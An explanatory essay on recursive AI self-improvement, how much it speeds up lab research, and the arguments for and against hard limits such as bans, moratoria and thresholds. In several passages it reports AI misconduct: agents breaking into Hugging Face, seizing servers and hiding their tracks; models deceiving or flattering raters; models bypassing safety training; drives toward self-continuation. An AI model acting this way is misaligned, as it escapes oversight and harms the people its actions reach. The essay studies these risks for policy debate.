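# Hard limits on AI research, including recursive self-improvement, and how researchers can be brought to accept them

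## What recursive self-improvement is and what kinds of limit have been proposed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build still more capable ones. In full RSI, an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. AI companies pursue RSI because it could speed up progress, first in AI and then in fields such as medicine. Critics, including some inside those companies, fear that it will produce systems that people can neither understand nor control. Some of these critics want a hard limit, which is a rule that forbids a research step outright instead of letting researchers weigh its benefits and drawbacks each time. By late 2026 the question had become practical, since AI systems were already doing much of the daily work at the companies that train the most capable models.

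I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

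Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to arrive. Improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth economists have a way to state what then matters. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Let *r* be the number of times the quality of the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the one before and the process feeds itself. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and the explosion dies down into ordinary progress. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up this question in July 2026 in one of the short pieces collected in METR's *Notes* (2026), on a new economic model of whether feedback from AI into AI research could sustain its own acceleration. (METR, short for Model Evaluation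 and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.)

### The loop inside a laboratory

At an AI company, the loop looks more like an office at work than like one machine designing another. Someone chooses a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code for a test, runs it on a small model, and judges whether the gain is real and likely to hold at full size. Changes that pass go into the training of the next large model, which the researchers then use in the next round.

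Coding is the part of AI research that AI has taken over most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Running experiments also takes a lot of engineering, and people are doing less of that too. In a video for investors, transcribed in November by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that moving Claude, the company's model, to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, he said, Anthropic gave the job to Mythos, one of its strongest models, which had Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had good reason to pick its best example.

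People still do most of the work of choosing research questions. A Reuters explainer that TimesLIVE carried in September 2026 described a Princeton-led study in which leading AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) managed the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. People also still judge the results and decide what goes into the next model, at least formally, but it is less clear how much real judgement they exercise. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues depend on models "even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues conclude that a person's approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. Selsam's remark is only one person's account, but it suggests that counting the steps where a human signs off doesn't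 show how much human judgement the loop contains.

### Partial and full self-improvement

Companies and journalists use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for quite different degrees of AI involvement in improving AI. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, found that some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean AI that pursues such improvement fully autonomously. RSI in the loose sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, meant the strict sense when he called RSI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", so he and Thickstun may not disagree about any fact.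 When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry", he was describing partial RSI, in which people remain in the loop.

A coding assistant is far from full RSI, and Anthropic describes where it stands between the two using a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On this scale, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads, and finally acts alone. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task end to end from a high-level request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output. Full RSI would need AI to act alone at every step of the loop, including choosing what to work on.

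Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. These figures are self-reported and rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much that work matters. If Claude leads the most routine quarter, the speed of research could still depend on the other three quarters.

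On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Use of coding agents at OpenAI has undoubtedly grown. A chart that Willison reproduced from OpenAI's post shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from close to zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" toward its next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028.

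### How much faster the work now goes

None of those figures shows whether better models are arriving sooner. The nearest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Its staff spent about eleven weeks on the assessment. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

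METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as adding that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index Anthropic keeps that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

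The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a slow baseline makes any later pace look fast. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

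A faster pace is evidence of RSI only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, AI supplied 0.8 of the rise in pace from 1 to 2. Without AI the pace would then have been 1.2, so the AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up progress compared with the pace without it, would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. METR considers the 80% very uncertain, so the 1.7 is very uncertain too.

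Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's analysis is independent but relies on Anthropic's data, and readers largely have to trust that the data support it.

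Other, much larger figures measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reported that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought and partly because speeding up an employee does not speed up the company equally. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as compact as the old, this increase implies that a researcher's total output has more than doubled.

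In a textbook model, research output is the product of coding and the rest of the research work, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research; with a weight of one half, it yields about 2.8 times. Kwa stressed that the assumptions were his own and that colleagues disagreed. Even a correct figure for one researcher would not apply to the whole company, because everyone's experiments compete for the same chips.

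In autumn 2026, Anthropic had partial RSI with a measurable effect, mostly from AI assisting people. METR heard of some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in this conclusion. Forecasts based on this kind of evidence vary widely. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, before most of these data existed, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

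### Autonomy as a separate matter

Proposals for limits often mention self-improvement and autonomy together. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval, and a system can have more or less of it whether or not it takes part in AI research. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat autonomy as one condition of catastrophe, alongside capability, access to outside systems and persistence. They also point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

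The year's best-known incident involved high autonomy but no self-improvement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. They acted on the outside world without anyone's approval, but they were not building a successor. Self-improvement could also happen with little autonomy. A model on a sealed network might propose training methods, with a person approving each run, and the next model might come out far stronger. A ban on unapproved action would cover only the first case, and a ban on AI-led research would cover only the second.

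### Four kinds of limit and whom they bind

A permanent prohibition is the simplest limit to state. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, declared that AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and help. The rule has no end date, but it forbids only full RSI. It could allow everything that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, provided that a person had approved it, which is why Bodkin and colleagues stress that people may approve steps they don't understand. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre goes further and calls on Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for laws that would require its competitors to do the same.

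A moratorium halts work until stated conditions are met. The statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute circulated in October 2025 called for a "prohibition", but this was in effect a moratorium with demanding conditions, because it could end once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public supported it.

A conditional threshold lets research continue until some measurement crosses a line, which triggers a halt or stronger safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy has such a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning line, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most such thresholds test what a model can do, but Bodkin and colleagues propose testing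 the researchers. Independent auditors would question a team about its own work, and a team that could not explain it without AI help would have to stop until it could.

A waiting period lets a company build any model but delays the model's use in AI research. Eli Lifland and co-authors proposed one in 2026, alongside caps on the computing power that such research may use. The wait has a larger effect as the self-improvement loop speeds up. Suppose a company needs four months to produce a new model with the help of the last one. A three-month wait lengthens each cycle from four months to seven. If AI later cuts development time to one month, the wait lengthens each cycle from one month to four. However good the models become, the company cannot complete more than four cycles a year.

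Any of these rules can apply to an individual, a research group, a company or a state. An individual can refuse a task or resign, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, but the employer can give the work to someone else. The audits just described apply to research groups. A team that fails one must pause its own contribution, and a team that fails repeatedly loses the right to release anything. A company can bind all its groups, and is the smallest party that controls a whole cycle of self-improvement.

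In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule that would restrict one company at a time. Whichever laboratory had the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard does not himself want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argued that people who do would have to follow this rule to be consistent. He claimed that the frontier would by definition not advance, but this does not follow, because the second-placed laboratory could use the best model to overtake the first.

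A state can bind every company on its territory, including unwilling ones, and states can bind one another by treaty. The wording of a rule matters as much as its reach. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were in internal deployment, meaning the company used them before the public could, so a law that took effect only when a model went on sale would not have covered them.

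## Whether some AI research should be forbidden outright

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI). BOL News, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported his view that no AI system should build a stronger successor by itself where people might lose meaningful oversight of the result. The ban would not cover the partial RSI that companies already practise. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that full RSI has not happened yet, so in 2026 the ban would not have stopped any work that either company admits to doing.

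In his 11 September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the year's incidents to the way companies train their models. He expects such behaviour to grow more severe as models grow more capable, unless developers change how they train them. An argument for a ban would need several steps beyond this diagnosis.

### From a dangerous loop to a ban

The argument for a ban depends on four claims about how AI systems and companies behave, and on a moral judgement about what people may risk.

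One claim is that people will become unable to oversee recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how this could happen even with a person approving every step. The approver stops following the reasons and lets the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system about its more capable successor. The claim holds only if AI produces research faster than people can check it, or research they cannot follow, and they have no trustworthy tool to check it for them. Selsam's remark that he barely looks at raw code suggests that human checking is already limited at OpenAI. Whether trustworthy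 checking tools will arrive in time is an open question.

The argument also assumes that a fault in one system can pass to its successors. Bengio explains where faults come from. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which carries the goals of the people who wrote it. They then train it by trial and error, partly by rewarding whatever human raters approve of, and a model can win approval by flattering or deceiving the raters. The result behaves as if it were searching for the actions most likely to earn reward, and a larger model trained for longer searches better. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings would help it towards almost any goal, so nobody needs to put those aims in deliberately. (Bengio stresses that "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when people speak of a plant seeking sunlight.)

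In a self-improvement loop, a model with such a fault would help write the tests and training data for the next one. The 2026 incidents show that such faults exist, but not that models pass them to their successors. Inheritance would matter only if faults passed to the next model more often than developers caught them between generations. A fault can also appear in a model whose predecessor lacked it. Conitzer cites work by Yong and Bach on reasoning models that, after further training on harmless material, used their own reasoning to bypass their safety training.

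The claim that a loss of control would be irreversible has the least direct evidence. In an AFP interview published by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio said that AI might one day act in the physical world without needing people, and that the destruction of humanity was one extreme possibility. He added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. That is true, but engineers can restart a banking system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not escape permanently either. A permanent loss of control would require a system that could keep running against its developer's wishes, with copies or resources out of reach.

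How likely that is depends on what a successful loop would produce, and Conitzer distinguishes three levels. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, hacking systems and proving theorems but staying mostly inside computers. It might run factories and robots while still reasoning in terms people can follow. Or it might think in ways people cannot grasp, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He is not sure anyone has given much thought to which of these to expect.

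The last factual claim is that a company which decides each time whether one more step is safe will gradually accept more danger, because money and rivals always push the same way. A story by Conitzer fits this well. Two tenants share a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit tiny candles without incident, until one day the shops have only very large ones, and the tenants carry on out of habit. Such drift is a reason for a ban only if the pressure outweighs any opposing pressure, such as from worried staff or customers. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, Bengio rejected the companies' claim that a race traps them. He said that they could slow down if they chose, but that nobody should count on it.

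Someone could accept all four claims and still oppose a ban, because they establish only that there is a risk. The case for a ban also needs the moral premise that a few people may not impose such a risk on everyone for the sake of faster progress. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Wiblin (2026) quotes Bengio as refusing "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad". Bengio's slides for the California State Assembly describe the potential harm as extremely severe and its likelihood as unknown. He draws from this the precautionary principle, that a lack of proof of harm does not justify going ahead. In New York he added an argument from consent, that everyone should have a part in decisions that affect everyone. That would count against a small group of companies deciding alone even if the danger were slight. A person who gives equal weight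 to patients who will die waiting for a cure could reject the premise about risk and still accept the argument from consent.

### Why a rule might do better than judgement

If judgement drifts under pressure, a company can protect itself by deciding early, before anyone knows which model is at stake or how much money depends on it. At that point, people have less reason to find the risk acceptable. This is called precommitment, which means giving up a choice now because one expects to choose badly later.

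Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose that in one year a company considers ten steps that are all too dangerous to take, and has a 10% chance of approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and one is enough when the harm is irreversible. The real odds are probably worse than this, since the people who estimate the risk often want to run the experiment, and each exception they allow makes the next look normal.

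Colleagues can also tell more easily when someone has broken a plain prohibition than when someone has weighed costs and benefits carelessly, since a careless weighing may look much like a careful one. With self-improvement, there may be no natural moment of decision. Conitzer observes that this is partly up to people, who could create such a moment by defining a clear red line.

The drawback of a rule is that it forbids harmless steps along with dangerous ones. If eight of the ten steps in the example were safe, the company would lose all eight and, without taking them, would not find out which they were. In his slides, Bengio calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which early action on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence has its own dangers.

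A mistaken rule may also be hard to lift. In October 2026, at a meeting held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. One person withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including repairing weaknesses in computer security, making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to make advanced AI serve human good. Most people at the meeting already thought RSI was a bad idea, so the group was not a neutral sample. Still, the group's difficulty with the task counts against both approaches. People who cannot agree on what would make RSI safe have no common standard for judging cases one at a time, and a ban that lasts until they agree could last indefinitely.

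### Setting a small chance of disaster against faster research

Whether to forbid research depends heavily on the size of the risk and on the alternative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let one unit be the benefit of one year of faster research, such as earlier medicines. Suppose that full RSI would bring one unit a year for fifty years, that an irreversible loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm, and that *p* is the probability of that loss if research goes ahead now.

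Going ahead is then worth (1 − *p*) × 50 − *p* × 1,000. A permanent prohibition brings neither the benefit nor the loss, so it is worth 0. A five-year delay leaves forty-five years of benefit. If safety work during the delay halves the risk, delaying is worth (1 − *p*/2) × 45 − (*p*/2) × 1,000.

| Risk of loss if research goes ahead now | Go ahead now | Delay five years | Prohibit permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
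| 0.1% | 49.0 | 44.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 39.5 | 39.8 | 0 |
| 4% | 8.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −55.0 | −7.3 | 0 |

If the only options are going ahead and prohibiting RSI permanently, going ahead is better by this calculation up to a risk of about 4.8%. If delay is also an option, it is best from just under 1% to about 8.6%, and permanent prohibition is best only above that. So at a risk of 4%, showing that RSI is better than a permanent ban does not show that it should start now.

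The result for delay depends on the extra years reducing the risk. If nobody uses them to make the next step safer, delay gives up five years of benefit and gains nothing. The size of the loss matters just as much. Someone who also counts future generations might put it at 10,000 units instead of 1,000. Delay then becomes the best choice once the risk reaches about 0.1%, and prohibition once it reaches about 0.9%, so prohibition is the best choice at the 1% risk that Bengio refuses to accept.

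Nobody knows the true value of *p*. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, asks how any benefit could be worth the one-in-six chance of doom that, it claims, the average researcher assigns. That probability would put the example well inside the range where prohibition is the better choice. But it covers AI as a whole, and a ban on full RSI would remove only the danger that comes from full RSI. People working with AI assistants might still reach the same dangerous systems some years later. The ban would then be only a delay, and its value would depend on how people used the time. Bengio's remark to AFP that "society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place" also supports waiting, but doesn't by itself support a permanent ban.

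Conitzer adds a second developer to the calculation. Each gains 1 from running RSI, and each run does an expected damage of *r* to both of them. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*; if neither does, each gets 0. When *r* is 1/4, both are better off going ahead, and a ban would leave each half a unit worse off. When *r* is 3/4, each loses half a unit if both go ahead, although each would still gain by going ahead alone, so an effective ban would help them both. When *r* is 3/2, RSI harms even the developer who runs it, and a developer who understood this would stop without a ban. In this version of the game, then, a ban is useful in the middle range, where both developers lose if both go ahead but the danger is too small to deter either one individually. It is also useful above that range if developers underestimate the danger. Incentives may explain why developers in that position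 go on anyway, but they do not settle whether the developers ought to stop.

### A ban on autonomous agents has a different target

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face had argued for another prohibition a year earlier, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked AI systems by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs its own code without human constraint. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

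This argument doesn't depend on a runaway loop, inherited faults or an irreversible disaster. An agent that leaks medical records already does the kind of harm Mitchell and her colleagues have in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company where Mitchell and her colleagues worked, which was striking evidence for their argument.

A ban on fully autonomous agents would cover full recursive self-improvement, because a system that builds its successor with no human involvement is fully autonomous. It would also cover agents that Bengio's ban would not, such as one that runs a company's accounts unsupervised and has nothing to do with AI research. Neither ban would cover a self-improvement loop in which a person approves every step without understanding it.

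Bengio proposed a wider rule in his speech to the Security Council, though he never mentioned self-improvement. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must first show independent experts that a system is safe to train. This puts the burden of proof on developers but allows the work once they have met it. Five days later, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, issued a statement headed *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). His request is less definite, because a limit on use could mean anything from a cap to a ban.

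### What the world would give up

Opponents of a ban argue first that society would lose the benefits of further AI research. BOL News lists faster scientific discovery, medical advances and solutions to difficult global problems among the benefits that supporters of continued development expect. A ban on full RSI would give up only part of this, since researchers could still use AI to design drugs and, under human direction, to improve AI. The loss would be whatever full RSI would achieve beyond what people working with AI can achieve anyway.

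For medicine that difference may be modest, at least in the early years. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, which says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If clinical trials determine how long the work takes, a faster laboratory shortens only one stage of it. This gives defenders of a ban only limited support, because if slow processes in the outside world hold back the benefits of RSI, they may also hold back some of the dangers, though hardly those that arise inside computer networks.

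Safety research is harder to judge, because a ban might slow the work that would make the ban unnecessary. Some researchers hope to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but thinks full automation would be self-defeating. The system that takes over the research would be the last one people aligned themselves, and they would have to get it right before they understood the dangers. He has the impression that even enthusiasts for automated alignment do not feel ready for RSI. If he is right, safety research is a good reason to permit AI assistance but not full RSI.

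In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bengio proposed building a different kind of AI, one that tries to explain the world and has no goals to pursue in it. Such a system could monitor an untrusted agent and block dangerous requests to it or dangerous outputs from it. In September Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop trustworthy AI. If the approach works, the world could get much of the science that AI agents would produce without building the agents. But nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the best agents at research, so it can't be counted on to make up for what would be lost under a ban.

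### Whether the danger is real or sudden

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, doubts that self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) he pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. Yet by his account science has advanced at a roughly steady rate while the people and money devoted to it have grown exponentially, because each new result takes more effort than the last. He expected self-improving AI to face the same growing difficulty, which would keep it below the growth economists' threshold for an explosion.

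METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which weakens the idea that AI would add little to AI research. The finding does not refute Chollet, since a process can speed up for a while and then level off. Conitzer also allows that recursive self-improvement may fizzle out. He adds that for decades AI methods worked worse than people had hoped, but lately some have worked much better than anyone expected.

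Chollet's objection is also a weaker argument against a ban than it first appears. If returns diminish quickly, full RSI is less dangerous but also less valuable, so a ban would give up little. Opponents who expect RSI to stall can't also say that a ban would deprive the world of enormous benefits. The worry about inherited faults doesn't depend on an explosion either, because a flawed model could pass on its flaws even if progress continued at an ordinary pace.

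A related objection is that AI research changes gradually and contains no single dangerous step to forbid. Conitzer's working group had this difficulty when it tried to define RSI. Gradual change also lets researchers notice faults while they are still minor and correct them before going further.

That works only if small failures give warning of large ones. Conitzer lists several failures of leading models from the past two years and is not sure that anyone clearly foresaw them. The lack of a natural stopping point is also one reason to set an artificial one. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though nothing special happens at 51. The objection does show that any limit on AI research will be partly arbitrary and will forbid some harmless work.

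### Whether AI would hold itself back

The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that self-improvement is less likely than people assume because AI systems would have reason to avoid it. Like people, an AI can't be sure that a more capable AI will share its goals. He imagines an AI that exists to make paperclips and builds a stronger one to collect steel. The stronger AI then takes apart its maker's hardware to use it for something else. Copying the original goal into the new system may not help. If each system counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete and the stronger one wins. A system may also have picked up goals in training that differ from the ones its developers wrote down, and then it would not know how to copy them.

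Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and making the improved system share its goals. A system that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger might go ahead without knowing the risk. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. He also thinks AI systems could agree among themselves to refrain in cases where rival humans would fail to agree.

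Critics have replied that much self-improvement carries little of this risk, because a system could run on faster chips or gather more knowledge without changing its goals. Salib grants that some changes are safer but expects them to bring smaller gains. A more serious gap in the protection he describes is that an AI that learned to make its successors share its goals would lose its reason to hold back, and those goals might still be bad for people.

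In 2026, companies ran the loop by instructing a model to help build the next one, so what the model would do on its own hardly mattered. Conitzer tried this on a small scale as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both without reluctance. The new model was far too weak to threaten anything, so this is a poor test of Salib's claim about powerful successors. But if a model did show reluctance, a company would have every reason to train it out. Salib's argument is more useful to the other side, because if even an AI cannot reliably pass its goals to a successor, a company that has made one model safe has little assurance about the models it builds next.

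### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard objects to restriction on political grounds. In the June 2026 thread that Willison reproduced, he wrote that people should open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". He accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same, and said that this both advances the frontier and widens the imbalance of power. Bengio also worries about the concentration of power, which he named as one of three global threats along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but he wants international rules that bind every company and country.

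Howard's complaint is strong against a limit that exempts whoever imposes it, but weaker against a ban that also binds the leading company, because that company could no longer pull further ahead by letting its models build their successors. Some concentration of power would remain, since officials and auditors would decide what counts as forbidden research, and large companies could afford lawyers to argue with them.

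Spreading RSI widely can raise the risk of disaster, by an amount that depends on how the developers' risks combine. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which RSI either always causes disaster or never does, no matter who starts it. Ten developers would then be no more dangerous than one, and the case for sharing RSI would be much stronger. He suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

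Openness might not spread the power very far either. The language model that Conitzer's AI trained for him was poor, largely because ordinary users get little computing power. Even if the best models and methods were free to everyone, the few companies and states with enormous data centres could still run the self-improvement loop faster than anyone else.

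## Where a line could be drawn and how a crossing would be measured

Enforcing a ban on full RSI requires a way to tell when a company has broken it, and in 2026 there was no agreed way to do so. According to the page for the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, there is broad agreement that RSI is a serious security risk, but none on which signs should lead to closer monitoring or to a pause. The institute expects RSI to arrive through many small gains, in the models and in the software around them, so there may be no single event marking its start.

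### Human approval

In January 2017, researchers at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI. Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous. It does not forbid building such systems, and it leaves open what counts as strict.

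A firmer line came seven years later from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those calling for red lines. HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI, also took part, as did the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

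Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people must explicitly approve any copying or improvement that an AI system carries out on itself, and must also help with it. No system should be "able" to do either alone. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not escape it by calling the successor a different product.

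Read literally, the word "able" means the line covers a model that could improve itself without approval but never has. A tester would have to let the model try in a sealed environment, and a failed attempt would not prove that it was unable. On a looser reading, the line covers only what a system has done, and an inspector could check for a crossing by looking up who approved each training run. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who were to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the line. They also wanted governments to register large training runs.

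The looser version is easy to satisfy. Someone who starts each run when the AI recommends it, and who pays for the chips, has given both approval and assistance. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, says people should keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". Most critics of RSI would agree, but a log of approvals shows only that people have control in name.

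### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

Three frontier developers have set self-improvement thresholds in their safety policies, but define them so differently that the same progress could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its help, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by an advance worth a model generation taking one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

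The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two lines. A model crosses the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It crosses the second if it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a similar cost. The framework doesn't specify how much faster progress must be to cross the first line, and the second would be hard to test without giving the model a team's work.

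Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Although this gives a number, the company gave two answers in November on whether it had reached it. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

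Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. Still, this would be awkward for a regulator. A rule about the company's expectations would have applied here, unlike a rule about each released model, but outsiders can't check what a company expects.

In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration at once and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

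### Acceleration caused by AI

Applying a line like Anthropic's requires choosing a starting pace. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI's "Critical" level uses 2024. A company that compared each year only with the year before could multiply its pace by 1.9 each year for three years, almost sevenfold in all, without crossing a line set at a doubling.

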